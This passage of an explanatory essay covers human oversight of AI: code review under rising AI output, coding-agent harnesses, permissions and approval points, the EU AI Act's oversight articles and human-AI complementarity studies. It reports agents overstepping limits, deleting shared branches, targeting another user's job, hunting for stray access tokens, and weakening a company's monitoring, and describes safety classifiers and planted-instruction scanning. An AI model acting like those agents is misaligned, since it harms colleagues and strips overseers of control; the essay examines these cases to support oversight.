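The measured share was 21 per cent. The calculation is rough because it treats the median reviewer as typical, but it fits the idea that people's capacity for careful review stayed the same while the work tripled.

Waiting times support this too. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of changes that got a review with comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit (a saved set of changes) to completion. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because a shrinking share of changes went through this kind of review.

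Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and the developers responsible for AI-written changes were not disproportionately busy fixing them afterwards. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss many defects and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. The company may have lost little if the automatic reviewers catch what the silent human approvals would have missed, but the study does not show whether they do.

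It also cannot show exactly how much of the doubling AI caused, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5, at a company with many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools. They advise companies to plan review capacity as carefully as coding capacity, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that nobody has read. Feigh and Pritchett asked for this kind of deliberate allocation.

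### From more code to a few more releases

Code in a pull request has to go through further stages before it becomes software that people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured these stages using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table combines their estimates for autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

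| Stage of production | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits, the usual measure of coding activity, rose by 180 per cent, and releases rose by 30 per cent. These figures slightly exaggerate the gap between commits and releases, because agents that work alone add commits but cannot publish releases. Without those agents, commits still rose by about 145 per cent. Lines of code are a poor measure, since AI tools tend to write more of them for the same job.

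To explain the decline, Demirer and colleagues modelled each stage as a combination of the output from the stage before and the effort that goes into assembling, checking and deciding. They fitted the model to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines. If output at one stage grows to g times its old level and people put the same effort into the next stage, the next stage grows to:

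- (0.75 ÷ g³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) times its old level

Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.28 times their old level. The formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, and the measured figure was 1.51. If the supply of code were unlimited, the first term would vanish and files would rise to only 1.59 times their old level. Applied stage by stage, the formula predicts that unlimited code would raise releases by about 9 per cent, roughly what autocomplete has already achieved. Doubling the number of pull requests, which are closer to release, would raise releases by about 25 per cent.

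These numbers are more useful for illustrating the bottleneck than for forecasting it. The model uses only two fitted values to describe five very different steps, and developers who save time on coding can spend some of it on testing and release. Pull requests also exceeded the model's predictions, because agents help with more than writing lines of code. But whatever the exact values, faster coding soon stops producing more software when later work needs human effort that stays fixed.

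Released software may also go unused. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat. The data don't show whether the extra apps were poor or people had no time to discover them.

### Where people are worth placing

At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests kept moving because people stopped reading some of them and commented on fewer. On GitHub, human work after coding held back releases. Giving every developer a faster agent would worsen the lack of review at the company and do little for releases on GitHub. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, that Demirer recommends smaller coding teams and more resources for late stages such as merging,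 releasing and maintaining software.

People who review code at the end of the process don't have to read all of it. Half the company's pull requests got a human approval with no comment, and some of those approvals may have been as empty as the testers' clicks. A company could instead sort changes by risk, as the MASAI trial sorted mammograms. AI review and automated tests would handle small changes that are easy to undo, and people would concentrate on changes to payments, passwords or the structure of the program. The choice of which changes people review matters a great deal if each reviewer can do only about three thorough reviews a month.

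Commands need a different rule because some of their effects are permanent. A person should see a command before it runs if it could do lasting damage and the person knows something the classifier does not, such as that a database labelled "test" holds real customers' records. The prompt should state the command's effect in plain words. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were also less likely to approve its riskiest actions, such as running destructive commands and reading secrets. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people check better when they have something concrete to check.

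How to divide work between people and machines depends on more than detection rates. The law requires human oversight of some systems, and someone has to answer for the result even when a classifier made the decision. Under auto mode, a developer can be responsible for thousands of actions that no person saw. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were requests for limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its actions.

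## Giving AI agents tools, instructions and limits

People can control an agent's work by checking its commands and code. They can also decide in advance what it can do by choosing its tools, instructions and permissions. The tools are affordances that people build for a machine, and an affordance depends on its user, so a tool that suits a programmer may work poorly for a language model.

### Commands built for a language model

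Early coding agents used the same command line as human programmers. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models are a new kind of user and need their own interface. The paper called this an agent-computer interface, which consists of the commands a model can give and the format of the results it gets back. Its system added special commands for viewing, searching and editing files.

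Printing a long file on the command line sends all of it to the model. The model has to process every line, including irrelevant parts that a person could skim past, and this costs money and can distract the model. SWE-agent's file viewer showed at most 100 numbered lines at a time and gave the number of lines above and below them.

The search commands listed up to 50 matches and displayed a message requesting a narrower search if there were more. Yang and colleagues also tried a search like those in programmers' editors, which shows one match at a time. The model tended to go through every match, which could use up its budget. It solved fewer tasks with this search than with no special search commands.

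Changing several lines of code from the command line is awkward, and the computer doesn't display the result. SWE-agent's edit command replaced a given range of lines with new text and then displayed the altered passage. If an edit would have introduced a syntax error, the editor rejected it and displayed the error. An edit had a 90.5 per cent chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2 per cent after one failed attempt.

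Many commands print nothing when they succeed. Programmers soon learn this, but it may confuse a model, so SWE-agent's interface also supplied a signifier, a message stating that the command had run successfully without output.

To test the interface, Yang and colleagues gave the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a fix works. The model solved 54 tasks (18 per cent) with SWE-agent and 33 (11 per cent) with the command line alone. They also report a larger gap of 10.7 percentage points, but that compares SWE-agent, which had seen a worked example, with a command-line agent that had not. When neither had seen an example, the gap was 9 points. They then changed one part of the interface at a time.

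| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| SWE-agent as designed | 18.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer that shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

A difference of three points is only nine tasks, so chance could explain the smaller drops. Without the edit command, the agent solved 23 fewer tasks, which is much harder to explain by chance.

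### What stronger models still need

By 2025 the same team had built an agent without any of these commands. mini-swe-agent has about 100 lines of code at its core and gives the model only a command line. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro it solved 74 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. This set differs from the 300 tasks used in 2024, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Still, the developers concluded that they no longer needed much of their earlier tooling, and SWE-bench now uses the minimal agent to compare models on equal terms. SWE-agent's commands had made up for particular weaknesses of GPT-4 Turbo that newer models no longer had, much as entries in the Fitts list went out of date.

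Companies still put much work into the harness, all the software around the model, including its standing instructions, tools and the handling of its past output. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested whether this work improves agents' performance. They ran seven models in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. They also reran unchanged combinations, because an agent's score varies between runs. No harness was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks in the typical comparison, as did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

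OpenCode was an exception with two models. With one, it scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses, apparently because it did not continue answers that hit a length limit. With the other, it beat the minimal agent by 14 points. Other researchers have found gaps of more than 20 points between harnesses, but Liu and Han point out that in one such comparison a harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one. Such gaps therefore partly reflect how well each harness was connected to the benchmark.

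Other recent tests had similar results. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own harnesses did no better than METR's default ones with the two models it tried. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared three harnesses on 50 tasks and found that success rates differed by 0 to 8 points. But the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process and companies charge for) used per solved task differed by a factor of 40. They linked the extra tokens to turns in which the agent neither edited a file nor gave a new command. Those turns also lengthen the wait for anyone supervising the agent.

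A simple harness can use more tokens than one with special tools. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), one model used twice as many tokens per solved task with the simple harness, while another used about the same number with every harness. The agents' working habits seemed to matter more for success than the harness did. Agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, though this is a correlation and may not be causal.

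The harness matters most when the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested two harness settings on a model with a window of only 20,480 tokens. The first kept the whole history and stopped when the window was full. The second shortened older results as space ran out and prompted the model to try something else when it kept repeating a failed command. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first setting and 72 with the second. With a window about 13 times larger, the two settings gave similar results.

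*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that developers should redesign software for machine users and treat agent-computer interfaces as a transitional step. Performance is now a weaker reason for such a redesign, since strong models do well with a command line built for people. Control is a better reason, because an agent with a command line can do almost anything its user's account can do, whereas a purpose-built command can be limited to one action.

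### Instructions as grants of authority

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents went further than their users intended. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and it may exist on the programmer's own computer, on a server shared with colleagues, or both. The agent deleted branches on the server whose names matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user wrote "cancel my job", referring to a task on a group of shared computers. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name without knowing whose it was.

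Both cases are failures of function allocation. The users wanted to delegate an action, but their wording also left the agent to decide which branches were old and which job was theirs. The agent had to guess at things the users already knew, and the users would have been accountable to their colleagues for the result. The table shows one way to make each request unambiguous.

| Request | What it leaves open | Clearer wording | Narrower permission |
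|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | What "old" means, which copies, and whether to delete them | "List the branches on my laptop that are merged and unchanged for 90 days. Delete only the ones I confirm." | Can delete local branches but not shared ones |
| "Cancel my job" | Which job, and what to do if none matches exactly | "Cancel job 4127. If it isn't mine or isn't running, stop and tell me." | Can cancel only this user's jobs |

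It makes sense to use both the clearer wording and the narrower permission. The wording works only if the agent follows it. The permission protects colleagues even if the agent misreads the request, but it would not stop the agent from cancelling the wrong one of the user's own jobs.

People will not write every request this carefully, so the agent has to fill some of the gaps. It can safely look things up, then ask one specific question before taking a step that could do harm. Asking "Delete these 14 branches from the shared server, including three that other people created?" rather than "Proceed?" gives the user something to check.

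The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode is instructed to read requests narrowly. It should treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. It still makes mistakes. Anthropic's example is a request to clean up a pull request, which does not authorise a force-push, a command that can overwrite the project's shared history. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

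When one agent passes work to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task at the handover, when it can still compare the task with the user's request. Web pages and files can also contain planted instructions, so another program scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about text that looks like an attempt to take control.

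### Permissions, undo and approval points

By default, auto mode trusts only the project the user is working on, but users can add their company's storage or internal services. More than twenty rules block actions such as mass deletion, turning off logs and running code from unknown sources. The classifier has to judge what an action would do, so an agent cannot get round a rule by writing a forbidden command into a file and then running the file.

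Because a model applies these rules, it can misapply them. A sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer, is a firmer limit. Anthropic describes it as safe but hard to maintain, since somebody has to configure each new capability, and giving the agent network access breaks the isolation. Narrow account permissions have a similar drawback, because an agent that cannot delete shared branches cannot do so even when the user wants it to.

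Making actions reversible is often less trouble. If the server had kept deleted branches for a month, the agent's mistake would have been only a nuisance, provided somebody noticed in time. But nobody can take back a payment, a sent message or a leaked password.

Named approval points are steps at which an agent must always stop and ask. Designers need to keep them few, because people stop reading frequent prompts, and revise them as the work changes. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) suggested that an advanced agent might need permission to go online, spend money, start copies of itself or run code. A coding agent now runs code all day, so it can't stop to ask each time, but asking before it spends money still seems sensible.

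### Available affordances in AI auditing

The same framework by Sharkey and colleagues, who worked at Apollo Research, brought the word "affordance" into AI auditing. They define a system's available affordances as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to it, such as an internet connection. This is a little different from Gibson's sense, because it separates what the surroundings offer from what the system is able to do. The separation lets an auditor describe three sets of capabilities:

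- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do with any affordances at all.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do now, with the affordances it has.
- **Reachable capabilities** are its contextual capabilities plus what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position.

A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers may be able to browse the web and find a calculator, which makes the sum a reachable capability. In a more worrying case from Anthropic's log, an agent that ran into a login error searched the computer's settings and files for other access tokens, which work like passwords. A list of the tools it had been given would not have shown what it could do with a token somebody had left there. An auditor therefore has to check what the agent can reach as well as what people meant to give it.

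Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to change a system's affordances, for instance by adding a tool, removing a safeguard or releasing it to more people. They argue that such a change can make a system more dangerous even if the model stays the same. But Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, which is too many to audit each in full. Auditors could concentrate on changes that let an agent reach something new, such as a payment system, and give routine updates a lighter check.

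Outside evaluators may also depend on the developer for this information. METR based its risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's statements about the model's affordances, so that part of the assessment depends on those statements being accurate.

### What people want to delegate and keep

Users may want to keep some tasks that an agent could do safely. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 everyday tasks in nine areas of life. Each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area, for a total of 2,601 judgements. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the whole task).

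| Area | Average (0 to 4) | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Communication, which included translating and scheduling appointments, came just behind travel, and one in four answers in that category favoured handing over the whole task. Work, physical health and creative projects all averaged slightly under 2. In personal finance, about as many people wanted AI to do everything as wanted it to do nothing, so no single default would suit most people.

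People wanted more automation when they trusted the AI more, had used it for the same task before or expected to save money. They wanted slightly less if they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. These are correlations, and the one with trust is unsurprising, since people who would hand a task to an AI presumably trust it to do the work.

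Participants who wanted at least some automation also described in their own words how the AI should work. In about two-thirds of the usable answers, they asked for help or collaboration, and in 48 per cent they asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself. In a quarter, they asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming" it. Another wanted proof that the agent had cancelled a subscription.

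Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and people keep the important decisions. The evidence that people want to keep these decisions is weaker than the evidence that they want AI to do much of the work, because only 8.8 per cent of the answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say. Other participants may have taken such control for granted, since the question did not mention it. The tasks were also hypothetical, and most participants already liked AI and used it often. People who have had an agent delete something important might answer differently.

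Wheeler and colleagues compare their results with an earlier audit by Yijia Shao and colleagues, which covered 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers in that audit most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary, so automating everything a machine can do would often go further than workers want.

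## The EU law on human oversight of AI

Employers usually decide how much of a task to automate, though workers may want to stay involved in it. The European Union has restricted that decision for some uses of AI. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of every AI system that it classes as high-risk. In July 2026, days before this requirement was due to apply, the EU postponed it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

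### What Article 14 requires

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement and migration. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices, which usually cover breast-screening software. AI that makes such a product safe, or is itself the product, is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Aircraft and road vehicles have their own safety laws, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

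A company cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having a person make the final decision. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, human involvement is required to comply with the high-risk rules but does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The guidelines also treat several linked AI agents as one system if their joint output serves a high-risk purpose.

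The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

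1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
2. remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

A person needs what Christoffersen and Woods called observability to understand and interpret the system, and directability to override and stop it. The duty on automation bias is limited because it concerns awareness, and a person can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who had heard of security incidents were more likely to approve an agent's actions without close review, so a warning on the screen may not be enough, though a provider might argue that it is.

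One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, calls for the system to have, where appropriate, built-in limits that it cannot override (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Such limits work even when the overseer is not paying attention.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

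A second reviewer adds more when the two checks are more independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer accepts 30 per cent of false matches. If two reviewers made unrelated mistakes, both would accept only 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). But they see the same blurred image and the same suggested match, so their mistakes are likely to be related. If the second reviewer accepts 80 per cent of the false matches that the first accepted, 24 per cent get through (0.3 × 0.8), which is only slightly better than with one reviewer. Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second would help, as with the two readers in German breast screening.

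### The deployer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. Deployers must also tell people when a listed system makes or helps to make a decision about them.

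These duties resemble Feigh and Pritchett's requirement that whoever receives a function must be able to perform it. But Article 26 sets no minimum for the number of overseers, the time they spend on each case or the share of errors they catch, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The July 2026 amendments also loosened the general duty to train staff. Companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

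### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties in Articles 14 and 26. For the uses in Annex III, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in the products covered by Annex I, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late.

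Under a further exemption, a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring filter first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market without the interface that Article 14 requires. Software companies change their products often, so many may not keep the exemption for long, but it gives them a reason to put off a redesign.

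### The standard for human oversight

A harmonised standard, rather than Article 14 itself, is supposed to specify what an appropriate interface looks like. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one, in August 2025.

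Only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026, and it covers providers' quality management under Article 17, not oversight, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported. The oversight standard is still a draft, which the German standards body, DIN, published on 7 August 2026 and opened to comments until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists much of what the Act leaves out, including how quickly a person has to react, what to do if overseers are overloaded, how to test for automation bias, and how to keep the reviewers of biometric matches independent of one another. It also lists a section on systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene in real time, a problem Bainbridge raised in 1983.

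In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European standards bodies, decided to speed up their work on the standards. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, they can skip the usual final vote and leave any comments for the next version. If they do this with the oversight draft, a fault reported in September 2026 could still be in the first edition. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission then has to check the standard against the Act before the standard gives a presumption of conformity.

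The public has had limited access to this work. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). In the meantime, companies can use national advice such as the practical guide to Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency.

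### A hiring filter

Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for several jobs. An AI filter scores every CV, passes the 200 with the highest scores to recruiters and rejects the other 1,800. Hiring is one of the uses listed in Annex III. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but never those that profile people, as this filter does. The table shows one way to meet Article 14.

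| What the recruiter must be able to do | What the provider could build | What the retailer could arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the filter's limits | Test results by type of job, language and group of applicants | Training that uses the retailer's own vacancies |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A mode that hides the score until the recruiter has rated the CV | Time to use this mode, and regular tests |
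| Interpret the score | A statement of what the score predicts, and the parts of the CV that affected it | Recruiters who know the jobs |
| Override it | A button that restores a rejected applicant, with no extra form | Authority to restore applicants without a manager's approval |
| Stop it | A pause that holds all rejections and sends the CVs to a manual queue | Enough staff to read the queue |

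The provider would also have to assess the filter, declare that it conforms to the Act and register it in an EU database. A retailer that builds its own filter takes on these duties too. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an organisation can become a provider just by creating an AI agent to sift CVs.

The retailer's main decision is which applications people read. If recruiters see only the 200 that pass the filter, they can catch unsuitable applicants it passed but not suitable ones it rejected, and those rejections are the errors that harm applicants. At three minutes per CV, reading all 2,000 would take 100 hours. Reading the 200 and a random tenth of the rejected ones would take 19 hours. If recruiters found 9 suitable people among the 180 rejected CVs they read, the filter probably rejected about 90 suitable people in total.

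To show that the oversight works, the retailer needs more than a record of how often recruiters override the filter. A low rate could mean that the filter is good or that nobody is checking, the same ambiguity as in the approval prompts of coding agents. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which take few resources but may miss ineffective oversight, with experiments, which take more resources and have to fit the setting. It also points out that nobody has clearly defined when oversight counts as effective.

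The retailer could run a fairly simple experiment, mixing 50 suitable CVs with wrongly low scores and 50 unsuitable ones with correctly low scores into the recruiters' ordinary work. The first group would show how many of the filter's mistakes recruiters catch, and the second would show how often they override it without good reason. Other recruiters would read the same CVs without scores, to show whether the filter was influencing people's judgement. If recruiters restored 30 of the 50 suitable applicants, their true rate of catching such mistakes could be anywhere from about 46 to 72 per cent. The Act sets no minimum for this rate.

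### Whether people can correct a biased system

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. He thought the policies could also do harm, because a nominal overseer makes a faulty algorithm look safe and lets the agency and the vendor avoid blame for it. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

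The EU's own data protection supervisor has similar doubts. EDPS (2025) defines human oversight as a person actively monitoring a system and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene. It examines the assumptions behind this, including that operators can do the task and have "fitting intentions". It recommends giving them enough time for review.

Two experiments on hiring support Green. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, though participants' own biases still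 affected their decisions. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose among similarly qualified job applicants of different races. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose each group equally often. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made them up to 13 per cent more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job, so a prompt to reflect may help a little.

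The participants in the second study made only about three decisions each, too few to notice a pattern. Real recruiters see more cases but have much the same difficulty. Suppose the retailer's filter passes 12 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women, with 1,000 applicants of each sex. A recruiter who checks ten men and ten women would expect about one of each to pass. Across all 2,000 applicants, 120 men and 80 women pass, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The retailer should therefore use software to count the results by group and make someone responsible for acting on them. Recruiters are better placed to notice an unusual CV that the filter has misread.

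Green's criticism applies more to Article 14 alone than to the AI Act as a whole, because the Act also has requirements for risk management, data and accuracy, and Article 14 treats oversight partly as protection against the risks that remain. But the Act does not require the public approval Green wanted, and the unfinished standard will largely determine how much evidence providers need to show that oversight is effective.

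### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described another danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447. The captain of Lion Air flight 610 was in a similar position, with responsibility but without full authority.

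The Uber crash in Tempe only partly fits the idea of blame without control, because the safety driver could have braked. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But Uber had designed the driver's job, and the NTSB blamed the company as well.

Article 26 offers some protection because it places its duties on the deployer. If the retailer gives a recruiter 1,800 rejections to check in an afternoon, it has probably failed to provide the necessary support, but it could still discipline the recruiter for missing a mistake. Records of workload, training and the time available for each case would help show whether the recruiter had a fair chance of catching the mistake.

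### What human oversight can still do

Oversight can be useful even when reviewers miss most errors, particularly if errors are rare but grave. If reviewers caught only one in seven false face matches, they would still prevent about 14 of every 100 wrongful arrests that would otherwise follow. When there are few matches, checking them takes little work. The benefit disappears if the police accept a less accurate system because they expect reviewers to catch its mistakes, the false security that Green described.

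Oversight also gives people someone to hold accountable and a way to contest a decision. Article 86 of the Act lets people ask for an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. The EU's data protection law allows fully automated decisions with serious effects only in some cases, and even then it gives people a right to human intervention.

Reviewing an appeal is easier for a person than routine monitoring. The applicant has already pointed to the mistake, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for it among hundreds of correct decisions. The applicant may also supply facts that the filter lacked, such as the reason for a career gap. A recruiter who handles a few appeals a week can read each CV properly, with the score hidden. But many rejected applicants will not appeal, because they can't know that the filter misjudged them, so the retailer would still need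 to check a random sample of its rejections.

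## Experiments on when people and machines do better together

A recruiter who reviews a hiring filter's decisions improves the result only if they judge those particular CVs better than the filter did. The same condition determines whether any person and machine together do better than the better of the two alone.

### The condition for complementarity

Suppose a machine is right in 90 per cent of cases. Its confidence is high in 80 per cent of cases, and it is right in 96.25 per cent of those. Its confidence is low in the other 20 per cent, and it is right in only 65 per cent of those. A person is right in 80 per cent of cases in both groups.

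| Who decides | Calculation | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The machine, always | 0.8 × 96.25% + 0.2 × 65% | 90% |
| The person, always | 80% of both kinds | 80% |
| The person takes the unsure cases | 0.8 × 96.25% + 0.2 × 80% | 93% |
| The person takes a random fifth | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% | 88% |

The last two rows have the same person, the same machine and the same amount of human work. The five-point difference comes entirely from which cases the person gets. In general:

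- accuracy together = machine's accuracy alone + share handed over × (person's accuracy on those cases − machine's accuracy on those cases)

The person must therefore do better than the machine on the cases handed over, even if the machine is better overall. Complementarity also requires the pair to do better than the person alone, so the machine must be better on the cases it keeps.

How much a person and a machine could gain by working together depends on how much their mistakes overlap. In the example, if their mistakes are unrelated within each kind of case, at least one of them is right 98 per cent of the time, which is the highest accuracy that choosing between their answers could reach. If their mistakes overlap as much as possible, that maximum falls to 93 per cent. Dividing the work also requires a signal that distinguishes the two kinds of case, which here is the machine's confidence.

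The calculation assumes that the person works without seeing the machine's answer. Seeing it can raise or lower the person's accuracy, as the screening experiments showed.

### What the meta-analyses found

In most experiments, people see the machine's answer to every case and then decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compares them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

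| People with AI, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better alone, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better alone, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better alone, when that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better alone, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

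People usually did better with AI than without it, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The real loss is probably a little smaller than the measured one, because choosing the higher of two scores after measuring them tends to favor a score raised by luck.

One set of experiments in the collection shows the pattern in the last two rows. The researchers used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, still below the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine's answer.

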